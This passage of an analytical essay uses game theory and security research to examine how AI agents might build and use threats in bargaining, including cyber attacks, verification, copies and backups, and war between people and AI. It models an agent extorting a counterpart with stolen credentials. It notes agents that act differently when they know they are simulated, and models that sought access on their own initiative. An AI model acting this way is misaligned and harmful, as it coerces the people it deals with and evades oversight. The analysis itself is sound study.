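Developers can limit who uses these skills. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals make attacks harder for outside customers. They are less effective against a company that runs its own model, or a model that seeks access on its own initiative, as some have done in incidents described later. AISI has found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, match closed models released only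 4 to 7 months earlier on cyber tasks.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

The same skills help defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and security researchers early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large American technology firms that had access with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. Firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

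Mosk concludes that the model helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers could exploit them. But the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. The share of flaws exploited fell because firms disclosed more of them, and attackers may never have found many of the additional ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite an older, similar argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that attackers are unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender finds, so finding it does little to reduce attacks. The data aren't enough to tell which reading is right. Mosk also notes that restricted access makes software safer in some countries than in others, and in a negotiation the firms without access would have the higher L.

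The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* makes the broader case for defenders. Glasswing found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, many of them years old, and repairing an old flaw removes it for good. An AI tool that Microsoft tested on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, took only about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw. The editorial also cites a Google finding that attackers had exploited only about 0.2 percent of the flaws disclosed in the first half of the year.

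Repair is much slower than discovery. The same editorial cites a study in which companies fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* reports industry estimates that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018 and under seven in 2025. Over the latest year, organisations' median time to finish installing repairs rose from 32 days to 43.

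Publishing a repair can help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* describes an attacker who began building tools four days after a supplier published a warning about its print-management software. The attacker broke into a real victim less than four hours later and eventually compromised at least 395 organisations in 48 countries. Investigators could identify only 12 that lost full administrative control of their networks, so other protections limited the damage.

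*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who chooses how much to spend on finding flaws and on ending intrusions, and an attacker who then responds. When attacks are cheapest, the defender's best policy is to put all the additional money into ending intrusions quickly. Compared with a policy that can only improve discovery, this cuts the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10, in the model's units. Agent 2's recovery system similarly lowers L by shortening the shutdown, though it doesn't keep agent 1 out.

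The long-run argument for defence also assumes that defenders spend money on it. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out, an attacker who invests something will have the advantage over a defender who invests nothing. Large technology firms pay to keep up, but many smaller organisations may not. The balance of attack and defence between two particular agents can therefore differ greatly from the balance across the economy.

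A temporary advantage may be enough for a threatener. Suppose agent 1 learned to exploit a newly published flaw in 7 days and agent 2's company took 43 days to repair it. The threat would then work in about five weekly negotiations, worth 75 units to agent 1 under the split-the-surplus rule. If agent 1 expected its access to expire, it would have reason to demand a schedule for the next three years instead of one for next week.

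### Economic and physical capacity

Cyber capacity has received most of the recent measurement, and the other kinds work on different timescales. The table gives a rough comparison.

| | Cyber | Economic | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | Low and falling | High, and using it also costs the threatener trade | High |
| Time to build | Hours to weeks | Months to years | Usually years |
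| Reuse | Until the target repairs the flaw or changes the password | Until the target finds another supplier | Long, for most weapons |
| Protection | Cheap for each flaw, but many flaws to cover | Stockpiles and second suppliers | Strong against invasion, very weak against nuclear missiles |

Cyber threats are the easiest to build, but also the easiest for the target to defeat. To prove that it has a password to agent 2's server, agent 1 may have to reveal enough for agent 2 to work out which password to change. A supplier, by contrast, can tell its customer exactly what it would cut off, because the customer can't quickly do anything about it. An agent that expected to bargain with the same customer for years might therefore prefer to make the customer dependent on it, even though this takes much longer than breaking into a server.

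Protecting against economic threats can lead to conflict. Jervis observes that countries that aren't self-sufficient try to secure supplies in case of war, and that this partly explains Japan's expansion into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. A company can usually protect itself well enough by holding a few months' stock or paying a second supplier.

Physical weapons take long enough to build that others can usually notice and respond. Ground forces also have an advantage when defending, and a traditional rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times as many troops at the point where it tries to break through. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because states can't defend against them and rely instead on being able to retaliate. Jervis argues that this has much the same effect as a strong defence, because retaliatory forces are relatively cheap to protect and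 neither side gains by striking first. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence would improve as both sides spent more, but think defence against swarms of drones might.

AI may blur the difference in speed, because many machines that do physical work are connected to networks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. Eurasia Review describes real attacks on refrigeration controllers at roughly 700 French supermarkets. An agent capable of such attacks could threaten to spoil a rival's stock without owning any weapons, but the rival could remove most of the danger by taking its refrigerators off the internet.

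## What changes when agents can see each other's capabilities and code

Letting agents see each other's capabilities can start an arms race that secrecy would have prevented. If agent 2 knows nothing about agent 1's password, it still holds out for 50 in the weekly talks, and agent 1 keeps 45 after paying for the password. If neither agent could ever learn what the other had, neither would build, because building would cost 5 and gain nothing. Once they can see each other's passwords, the prisoner's dilemma returns, both build, and each keeps 45.

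Agents can't count on that kind of secrecy, because whoever holds a password can choose to reveal that they have it. Agent 1 could prove that it has one by logging in to the other company's servers and leaving a harmless file there. Without inspections, it would find it much harder to prove that it has no such weapon, since it would have to show that no copy of the password exists anywhere.

### Seeing a build-up in time

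Visibility also gives the target a chance to respond. Suppose each agent can see the other buy a password and still has time to buy one before the talks. If agent 1 buys one, agent 2 is better off buying one too, because it would get 45 instead of 35. Agent 1 can foresee this, so it expects to get 45 if it buys and 50 if it doesn't, and neither agent buys a password.

This works only if the other agent has time to respond. If getting a password takes an hour and the agents check on each other once a day, an agent that obtains one just before the talks gets 60. Early warning therefore does more to restrain slow projects, such as missiles, than quick ones.

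Transparency makes it harder to build a commitment device in secret, but it also makes the device more useful. Clifton points out that a country that monitors another carefully will probably notice it building a doomsday device. But the device works as a commitment only if the other country can see it.

The agents could instead agree not to build the capacity to threaten, and let each other check for compliance. States rarely make such agreements, although arming wastes resources that they could share. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains that monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's arms to assure others that it is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security.

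Suppose both agents would keep 45 units each if they bought passwords, and 50 each if they agreed not to and allowed inspections. Agent 2's systems are badly built, so an inspector working for agent 1 might discover a way in. Agent 2 would then lose 15 units, so it should accept inspection only if the chance of this is below one third. If the agents will negotiate for ten weeks, each would still spend only 5 units on passwords, but agent 2 would now lose 150 units from the discovery. It should then refuse inspection unless the chance is below one in thirty. Arms control is hard to arrange here because agent 2 would save little by giving up passwords compared with what it could lose through an inspection.

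Better monitoring instruments don't necessarily help. Small satellites and AI can collect and process more information about an agreement, but *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that if the same information also improves espionage, each gain in transparency takes away more of the inspected state's security.

Inspectors also have to decide what counts as a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the dilemma for states that want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Tools that find software flaws pose the same dilemma, because agent 1 needs such a tool to look after its own servers.

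### Capacities that agents lose by showing them

Agent 1 may lose its password by proving that it has one, and states have the same problem with weapons that depend on secrecy. *Conceal or Reveal?*, by Green and Long, explains that if states keep such weapons secret, adversaries remain "unimpressed" by the real balance of power, but if they reveal them, adversaries may find countermeasures. The article argues that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated and the adversary probably couldn't respond.

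A single software flaw is a poor thing to reveal, because the target can often repair it. An agent that can easily find new flaws is in a better position. Suppose agent 1 spends 5 on each of two ways into agent 2's servers. It reveals the first, which agent 2 closes, and claims to have another. If agent 2 believes this, agent 1 gains 15 after spending 10. Revealing the first flaw showed that agent 1 is good at finding flaws, and agent 2 can't remove that skill by repairing its servers.

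Transparency therefore weakens some kinds of capacity but not others. If agent 2 could read all of agent 1's files, it would find the password and change it, so full visibility would disarm both agents of most cyber weapons. A supplier's threat to a dependent customer would stay just as strong and become easier to believe.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Software agents might also inspect the program that decides what the other will do. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from an idea that he traces to the mathematician John von Neumann, that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He imagines two users who each submit a program to a shared computer. The programs decide whether to let the public use their owners' disk space, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Each user can submit the following program:

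*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Suppose two users play a prisoner's dilemma once, each through a program that can read the other's code. Each could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. If both submit it, both cooperate. If one user switches to a different program, the other's program defects, and the user who switched does worse. The two programs therefore form a program equilibrium, in which neither user would gain by submitting a different program. The users need no court to enforce a contract.

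In the cluster case, the program would buy the password only if the other agent's code were different from its own. Two agents running this program would keep 50 each. If agent 2 switched to a program that bought the password, agent 1's program would detect the difference and buy one too, leaving agent 2 with 45. An agent running this program can therefore credibly commit to staying unarmed if the other agent's code shows that it will do the same.

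Tennenholtz also proved a more general result. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to if it responds as well as it can. Any achievable set of payoffs that gives every player at least its threat point can be a program equilibrium. In the building game, each agent's threat point is 45, the best it can do if the other builds. So 50 each is an equilibrium, but there are others. For example, agent 1's program could buy the password one time in three while agent 2's never does. Agent 1 would average about 53 and agent 2 45. Agent 2 could not gain by switching programs, because agent 1's program would then buy the password every time.

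Suppose now that agent 1 already has the password, agent 2 has none, and their programs conduct the whole negotiation. Agent 1's program can shut down the servers unless agent 2's program accepts a given division. This lowers agent 2's threat point to −40, so agent 1 could get 50, 65 or even 140 in a program equilibrium. Readable code makes promises believable, but also threats, including one-off threats that agent 2 would otherwise ignore. The theorem does not predict which equilibrium the agents would reach.

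Tennenholtz's program is also fragile. If agent 2's programmer had added one comment to the code, the two programs would no longer match and both agents would buy passwords. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, build on a more tolerant design by Caspar Oesterheld. His program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and does what that program would do against it. Without the unconditional cooperation, two such programs would simulate each other forever. If the probability were 5 percent, the chain of simulations would end after about 20 steps on average. The program could then be exploited 5 percent of the time, but an agent that always bought the password would average 45.75 against it, which is still less than 50.

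Code may also fail to determine what an agent physically does. Clifton gives the example of two robots that play a prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program but has no proof that the program controls which button the other robot presses. He calls this a credibility gap. The gap would be wide for a promise to stay unarmed, because agent 1's program could comply with the promise while another program, or an employee, kept the password.

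### Showing something only on conditions

An agent may be willing to show its strength but not everything else an inspector would see. DiGiovanni and Clifton model this with two countries on the verge of war.

The countries dispute a territory worth 100. If they fight, each loses 10, and country 2 wins 70 percent of the time if its army is strong and 30 percent if it is weak. Country 1 thinks a strong army and a weak one are equally likely, and it makes one offer. A weak country 2 would accept 20, but a strong one would need 60. Country 1 does better on average by offering 20 and fighting if country 2 refuses than by offering 60. If country 2 is strong, it refuses, and the war leaves it with 60 on average and country 1 with 20.

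Country 2 could avoid the war by letting inspectors assess its army. But the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point, and it would lose 15 in a sneak attack there. That would leave it with 45 of the 60 it would receive, which is less than it expects from war, so it prefers to fight.

Conditional disclosure solves this. Country 2 commits to admitting the inspectors only if country 1 commits to offering 70 if the army proves strong and to not exploiting the weak point. Country 2 then gets 70 and country 1 gets 30, each 10 more than after a war. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that conditional commitments like these let players reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure if the others were punishing it.

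If country 2 could show its army without showing its weak point, it would need no conditions. A strong country would always show its army, so a country that refused would reveal that it was weak. Economists call this unraveling. DiGiovanni and Clifton suspect that advanced AIs would often be unable to separate the two kinds of information, because an agent that shares its source code or all of its neural network's parameters may also reveal how to exploit it.

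Conditional disclosure prevents the war but does not make a strong army any less valuable. With disclosure, a strong country 2 gets 70 and a weak one gets 30. Without it, a strong country 2 gets 60 and a weak one accepts 20. A strong army is worth 40 to country 2 in both cases.

### Why an agent might prefer not to look

Each agent would like the other to see its demands clearly, but may not want to see the other's demands clearly. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) models a claimant who takes part of a disputed resource and a responder who sees only roughly how much. One example is military building on contested islands, where the responder can't be sure what an installation is for. If the responder always gave way, the claimant would take even more than the resource is worth, so the responder has to fight when the claimant appears to have taken too much. Some conflicts therefore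 happen even though both sides know each other's preferences, but they become rarer as the responder sees more clearly.

Wolitzky finds that when the two sides take turns making claims, a player benefits from having its own claims seen more precisely and from seeing its opponent's less precisely. He suggests that a firm with skilled lawyers and a busy chief executive may benefit from sending clear contracts and giving counteroffers little attention.

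It also matters whether the claimant can see what the responder sees. Suppose agent 2 says it will end the partnership after three unexplained attempts to log in to its servers. If both agents can read the log, agent 1 will notice if agent 2 lets a fourth attempt pass and will stop taking the limit seriously, so agent 2 has a reason to enforce it. If only agent 2 can read the log, it can overlook the fourth attempt without agent 1 knowing. Wolitzky shows that deterrence then fails for a large class of strategies.

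In DiGiovanni's June 2026 model, two AI agents choose what to see as part of the bargaining. They first go through a pre-bargaining phase, which ends once each knows which program the other has committed to. Until then, each can commit to limits on its own program, open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare. Preparation includes thinking and developing new capabilities, so an agent could use this phase to acquire a password.

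A program can make its demands depend on the other agent's code. In one of his examples, an agent demands everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give in. Otherwise, it insists on at least half and fights if they disagree. Such a program gains when it can read the code of an agent that is willing to concede, so that agent would do better with a program that visibly refuses.

DiGiovanni also explains why an agent might close a channel. Suppose agent 1 wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that it will. In the meantime, agent 2 might commit to a high demand, expecting agent 1 to learn of it and adjust. If agent 1 visibly stops listening, agent 2 has less reason to make that commitment. But agent 2 can also stop listening, and then both may commit to demands of 65 and shut down each other's servers.

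The model assumes that all commitments are credible, neither side has private information and only two agents are involved, so it leaves out reputation. Unlike most models in this field, it does not assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium. It identifies moves an agent might make but does not estimate how often agents would make them.

### Simulating the fight

If two agents could see everything relevant about each other, they could work out who would win a fight and skip the fighting. Clifton gives an example adapted from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries dispute a territory worth d. Country 1 would win a war with probability p, and each side would lose c from the fighting itself. On average, war gives them pd − c and (1 − p)d − c. If both trust a simulator in which country 1 wins with probability p, they can let one run of it decide who gets the territory. They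 then receive pd and (1 − p)d on average, so each is better off by c. This works even if they can't divide the territory.

If the territory is worth 100, each side loses 20 by fighting, and country 1 has a 70 percent chance of winning, a real war gives country 1 an average of 50 and country 2 an average of 10. A simulated war gives them 70 and 30. If the countries were evenly matched, each would average 30 from a real war and 50 from a simulated one. Raising its chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent is therefore worth 20 to country 1 in both cases, so it has as much reason to buy weapons for a simulated war as for a real one.

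The simulator also has to be accurate, and Clifton doubts that the two sides would easily agree on p. He suggests they might rely on a trusted third party to estimate it from public data, although they would then have to agree on the third party. Only visible weapons would count under such a system, so a country might buy weapons mainly to display them. A country also has no reason to accept a simulated war over something its rival would never fight a real war for.

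### Paying an agent not to build

Agents that can verify each other's promises can avoid the losses from acquiring weapons as well as those from fighting. If only agent 1 can get a password and does so, it keeps 60 units and agent 2 gets 35, as before. If agent 1 could prove that it would never get one, they would have 100 units to share. Agent 1 would accept 60 or more and agent 2 would accept 35 or more, so they could agree on any split that gives agent 1 between 60 and 65. If they divided the 5 units saved equally, agent 1 would get 62.5 and agent 2 would get 37.5.

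Agent 1 now receives 12.5 more than an equal share without building anything. Agent 2 is paying for agent 1's latent capacity.

Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, finds the same pattern in a model of states that try to buy out one another's nuclear programmes. The rising state doesn't build if its rival would credibly go to war to stop the programme, or if the weapons would cost too much. Otherwise, the rival immediately offers concessions that match the value of the programme, and the rising state accepts them. The deal lasts because the rising state would start building if the concessions stopped.

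When weapons are cheap or reusable, the price of agent 1 not getting one is close to the full value of the threat. Over ten weekly negotiations, a password would leave agent 1 with 645 units after its cost, so agent 1 would want at least 64.5 units a week not to get one. Agent 2 would receive between 350 and 355 units in total, instead of the 500 it could expect from a counterpart that could not get into its servers.

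Such deals can even create a new incentive. Suppose agent 1 can get a password at a cost of 5, but only after developing the skill of breaking into servers. The table shows what agent 1 keeps from one negotiation if developing the skill costs 8 or 11.

| | Skill costs 8 | Skill costs 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Does not develop the skill | 50 | 50 |
| Develops it and gets the password | 52 | 49 |
| Develops it and agent 2 pays it not to get the password | 54.5 | 51.5 |

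At a cost of 11, the skill is worth developing if agent 1 can sell a promise not to get the password, but not if it has to get the password. Verified promises reduce the number of weapons, but they also make it more profitable to develop the ability to build them.

States have used nuclear technology this way. Volpe (2015) argues in *Proliferation Persuasion* that bargaining is one reason so many states have acquired the means to make material for nuclear weapons and then stopped. In the 1960s, Japan played up the prospect of going nuclear to press the United States to return Okinawa. In 2003, Libya gave up its enrichment capacity in exchange for relief from sanctions.

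Volpe also finds that as a state gets closer to a bomb, its threat to build one becomes more believable but its promise not to becomes less so. He concludes that a state has the most bargaining power when it first acquires the technology, and that later progress brings diminishing returns. North Korea, for example, was more willing to offer assurances in 1994 than to disable its weapons programme in 2007.

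This is a problem because the 62.5 units depend on a promise that agent 2 can verify. If agent 1 could write a tool for disabling servers in an afternoon, it would resemble a state that is very close to having a bomb. Agent 2 would believe that agent 1 could build the tool, but would have little reason to pay a lump sum for a promise that agent 1 could break the next day. Agent 2 might instead pay week by week, as in Spaniel's model, or spend the money on protection.

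Payments can also fail to stop an agent from building a threat if it is about to lose the ability to build one. The abstract for Spaniel's talk *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Freeman Spogli Institute, 2016) gives this as one reason why states build nuclear weapons even when a deal would suit both sides. If agent 2 planned to replace its servers next month with ones that agent 1 could not break into, agent 1 would expect the payments to stop then and would have reason to get the password now.

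Some participants in online discussions of AI expect advanced AIs to avoid arms races. In their view, the AIs would compare their strengths, work out what they would lose in a race and a war, and merge into one system that pursued a mixture of their goals. But by this argument, the merged system would give more weight to the goals of an AI that could have done more damage, which is the pricing-in of agent 1's password on a larger scale. An AI that expected to merge would therefore have reason to become more dangerous first, or at least to appear so. The argument also depends on the AIs being able to measure each other's strength, but a strong AI might lose its advantage by revealing its strength, and a weak one might stall or exaggerate.

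### What agents can verify today

All these deals need much better verification than anyone can now provide. For an agent built by machine learning, reading the source code means reading its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set in training. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* says that this kind of full transparency is often unrealistic. A company has commercial reasons not to give its weights to a competitor, and a competitor that had them would still struggle to predict how the agent would behave.

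Agent 2 could run a copy of agent 1 and watch what it does. But DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that a program that knows when it is being simulated can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. In their design, programs get no information about whether they are being simulated. They wrote in 2022 that the transparency and commitment they were modelling were beyond the systems of the time. In a 2026 post, DiGiovanni still listed interpretability tools that would make commitments verifiable as something AIs might develop.

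Work on international agreements has concentrated on the large numbers of chips that developers use to train and run AI, which are easier to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how governments could locate these chips, confirm that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and check that safety test results are authentic. It uses limits on training compute as a stand-in because the science of AI safety is not yet developed enough to identify dangerous systems directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes accounting for all large-scale computing, which it considers less intrusive than tracking other resources. Even with perfect tests, a government might have no way to run them confidentially, or might not know that a hidden model existed.

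An article in War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's dilemma to such schemes, warning that the access inspectors need can reveal vulnerabilities that the other side could exploit in a later crisis. It adds that some arms control treaties worked partly because both sides accepted parity. States in an AI race may not accept it if they think the winner could gain a lasting monopoly.

Counting chips would also miss most of what matters in the cluster case. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's simulated company took far too little computing power to stand out in any record of large-scale computing, and using a stolen password takes none. An inspector who searched all of agent 1's machines would still have to rule out a copy of the password on somebody's phone. Agent 2 can more easily change the password, which makes any copy useless and requires no evidence about agent 1.

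## What copying, backups and cheap conflict change

Agent 2's recovery system worked because software is easy to restore. The agents are also software, unlike people and states, and this changes all three terms of the incentive: the loss a threat would impose (L), the cost of carrying it out (c), and the cost of building the capacity (k).

### What a backup protects

Suppose agent 1 threatens to delete agent 2 instead of shutting down its company's servers. If agent 2's owner saves a copy every night, agent 2 would lose a day's work and the time it takes to start the copy, whereas a human negotiator who was killed would lose everything. If agent 2's loss comes to 10 units, and agent 1 would lose the same 10 in legal trouble as it would from the shutdown, the threat is worth (10 − 10)/2, or nothing. Agent 1 would have spent 5 on it and still get 50. Reusing the threat for ten weeks wouldn't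 help, because it would be worth nothing each week.

Agent 1 could try to delete the backups first. If finding and deleting them cost another 8, and agent 2 would then lose 40, agent 1 would spend 13 in total to gain 15. Agent 2 can prevent this by keeping one copy on a disk that isn't connected to anything.

But a backup protects only what it contains. A restored agent still needs a machine to run on, and machines are slow to replace and easy to find. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that if uploads, hypothetical software copies of human minds, all lived in a few giant cities, a few large bombs could kill every one of them. Backups don't protect secrets either, since every copy of a file is another place to steal it from. They also can't restore a reputation once customers have read the stolen files.

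Backups also do little to protect the agent's principal. In the original example, the company bears the loss of 40 from a week without servers. Even if Agent 2 were running again within the hour, the company would still be without servers for the week. An attacker facing a well-backed-up agent would therefore do better to threaten the people the agent works for.

Backups give one side a bargaining advantage if only that side can be restored. Suppose agent 1 now acts for itself and negotiates with a film-maker who rents half the cluster. The film-maker would lose 40 if attacked and agent 1 only 10, and either would lose 10 by attacking. If both are armed, a failed negotiation leaves the film-maker at −50 and agent 1 at −20, so agent 1 gets 65 in a deal. It would get the same 65 if the film-maker were unarmed. The film-maker therefore does best to stay unarmed and save the 5 units, while agent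 1 does best to arm.

### One capability, many copies

Copying mainly lowers k. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers what copying would mean for brain emulations, hypothetical programs that reproduce the workings of a human brain. Their owner could train thousands of copies by different methods, keep the one that performed best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Today's AI models are not emulations, but they can also be copied. Once somebody has paid to develop a skill, running another instance that has it takes only computing power.

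A password opens one company's servers, but the skill of breaking into a common type of server works on many. If that skill costs 100 units to develop, agent 1 wouldn't develop it for a single negotiation in which it would gain 15. With 20 copies negotiating with 20 companies, the total gain is 300 and the cost is 5 per negotiation, the same as the original password. With 1,000 copies, the cost falls to 0.1 per negotiation. A low threat sensitivity λ would then give almost no protection, because spending 100 across 1,000 negotiations is worth it if λ is above 1/150, while spending 5 on one negotiation was worth it only if λ was above 1/3.

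This has limits. If all the companies run the same software, the first to report the flaw could end the threat to the others, so the copies would have to make their demands at about the same time. Defenders can copy their own tools too.

Copies also need processors. Eckersley and Sandberg's *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) concludes that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights to processor time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if processor time were easy to steal. An agent that could steal it could run a thousand copies for little more than the cost of one, and the same break-in would give it both the capacity to threaten and the machines needed to use that capacity.

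### Copies that act together

Schelling observed that a mob of twenty may fail to overpower a man with six bullets if its members can't coordinate. Copies might coordinate more easily. Shulman describes "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Their owner could test a saved version thoroughly, run copies of it for a short time, and delete them before experience changed their values. The copies would then share the same motives and could act together without laws to enforce their cooperation.

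Such a group can more easily justify carrying out a threat. Suppose 20 copies of agent 1 are each demanding 65 units from a different company, and one company refuses. Shutting down its servers costs 10 units. If this convinces the other 19 companies to pay, it protects 285 units. An agent negotiating alone needs many weeks to build a reputation for carrying out threats, but the copies could do it in an afternoon.

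The targets might be copies too. If one instance of agent 2 refuses and suffers the shutdown, it ends up with −40 instead of the 35 it would have kept by giving in, a loss of 75. But if its refusal persuades agent 1 to leave 19 other instances alone, those instances keep 285 more in total. Each group would then have a reason to accept one shutdown rather than back down, and it is hard to predict how many shutdowns would happen before one group backed down.

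Agents that are copies of each other are not necessarily allies. Agents 1 and 2 might be instances of one model, sold by one developer, and still want different hours because they work for companies with different needs. Even Tennenholtz's programs, which cooperate with exact copies of themselves, could still negotiate over how to divide the schedule.

Copies could also make it safer to admit inspectors. Shulman suggests that rival governments could staff joint monitoring teams with copies, limit the teams to short, public messages, and regularly return the copies to an earlier saved state so that they forget what they have seen. In the cluster case, a copy of agent 1 could search agent 2's machines for stolen passwords, report yes or no, and then be deleted. This would remove much of the risk that made inspection a bad deal for agent 2. But agent 1 would have to trust agent 2 not to tamper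 with the copy or keep it.

### A copy in the other side's hands

An agent that held a copy of its counterpart could use it in several ways, including to rehearse negotiations. Agent 1 could run the weekly negotiation a thousand times against a stolen copy of agent 2, find the lowest offer the copy accepted, and make that offer to the original. Agent 2 could reduce the damage by basing its decisions on information the copy didn't have.

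Agent 1 could also hold the copy hostage. A threat to delete it would be weak, because the original would carry on. Agent 1 could instead threaten to publish it with all the company's secrets, retrain it to work against its owner, or run it in conditions it would hate. The last threat matters only if agent 2 or its principal cares what happens to the copy. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a similar case for people, in which a machine destroys your body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly more than a third leaned towards saying that you survive, and slightly fewer towards saying that you die. An AI system's attitude to its copies may depend on how developers train it.

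This kind of hostage is also hard to return, because agent 1 could hand back one copy and keep another. Suppose publication would do 40 units of harm to agent 2's company, and agent 2 thinks there is an even chance that the copy will leak even if it gives in. Giving in then prevents only 20 units of expected harm, and the threat is worth (20 − 10)/2, or 5, instead of 15. Agent 1 would gain from being able to prove that it had deleted every copy, but that is as difficult as proving that it has no password.

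### When fighting costs little

A person or state that carries out a threat usually suffers harm beyond the effort involved. Soldiers die, the victim retaliates, and other partners become wary. An agent that can be restored from a backup has less to fear from retaliation. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, where a surprise attack would completely destroy the victim but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90 percent chance of death, but a superorganism of copies could replace its lost members as it built new hardware, so the loss would be no worse than its routine deletions.

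Reputations that don't last may also lower c. Hammond and colleagues note that agents may inspire little trust by default, partly because their owners can easily create and destroy them. An owner could delete an agent that had carried out a threat and send a new one to the next negotiation under another name. The new agent would also find it harder to make its promises and threats credible.

If c falls from 10 to 0 in the cluster case, the threat of a shutdown is worth 20 instead of 15. The threat is also easier to believe, because agent 1 would lose nothing by shutting down the servers after a failed negotiation. Even a tiny deposit with a third party would then give it a reason to go ahead. The password is worth buying for agent 1 if agent 2 thinks the chance of a shutdown is more than one in four, rather than more than one in three.

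Cheap conflict can also make negotiations more likely to fail. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in a study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the puzzle that wars are costly, so two rational sides should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. If side A would win with probability p, and the costs of war to the two sides are cA and cB, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between

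p − cA and p + cB

where the costs are fractions of whatever is at stake. With a stake of 100, equal odds and costs of 10 each, either side can expect 40 from a war, so any share for A between 40 and 60 suits both. With costs of 1 each, the range shrinks to between 49 and 51.

The bargaining range narrows in this way only when fighting decides who gets the prize. A shutdown leaves the cluster idle, so agents 1 and 2 always have 100 units to lose by failing to agree, however few resources the shutdown takes. If they could fight for control of the cluster, Fearon's range would apply.

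Two sides that knew everything about each other would still find a settlement within a narrow range, but a small mistake can now be enough to make them miss it. Suppose they are dividing 100 units, and each believes it has a 55 percent chance of winning them all in a war. If each would lose 10 units by fighting, each expects to end up with 45, and an even split satisfies both. If each would lose only 1, each expects 54, and no division of 100 can give both of them that much.

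Fearon's example of such a disagreement is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan knew more about both armies, but Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

A side whose own costs are low also has reason to demand more. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning, and A thinks war is equally likely to cost B 10 or 28. B would agree to give A 60 either way, but would give 78 only if war would cost it 28. If war costs A 10, demanding 78 brings it 59 on average, so it asks for 60 and there is no war. If war costs A only 1, demanding 78 brings it 63.5 on average, so it asks for 78 and ends up fighting half the time.

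An advantage in striking first has a similar effect to overconfidence. If whoever attacks wins 55 percent of the time, a stable agreement is possible when losses from fighting are 10 but not when they are 1, even if both sides know the odds exactly. Fearon doubts that this has often caused wars by itself. It could matter more between software agents, because an attack that took down a rival's servers might also remove its ability to hit back.

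### People on one side, AI agents on the other

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and AI systems that have different goals, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as people. Goldstein thinks information failures and commitment problems are especially likely when the two sides have similar power. Weaker systems would pose little danger, and the model would stop being useful for far stronger ones because they would lose almost nothing by fighting.

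People would struggle to estimate their chances of winning a war against AI systems. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a probability of victory, and there is no record of past wars between people and AI. AI systems are also hard to interpret, behave unpredictably in new situations, and might fight mainly over data and networks. They might find the odds just as hard to estimate, but this would matter only if the two sides reached different estimates. Goldstein expects the estimates to differ because people and AI systems may analyse evidence in different ways, and because many people may assume that AI will always be docile. A side that is certain of winning sees no reason to bargain. Bluffing would add to the confusion, since neither side could easily check the other's claims.

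These arguments are stronger for people's view of AI than for AI's view of people, whose weapons and past wars are well documented. A capable AI might therefore know the odds fairly accurately but would still have to convince people of them. It could demonstrate its strength, but a convincing demonstration might do damage or reveal a weakness in people's defences that they could then repair.

The commitment problem comes from changes in power. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts can make bargaining break down and lead to war. Goldstein expects AI systems to keep getting stronger as developers use more data and computing power, with occasional sudden jumps and perhaps faster growth if the systems improve themselves. AI models' attack skills have grown rapidly in AISI's tests, which gives some idea of the possible speed.

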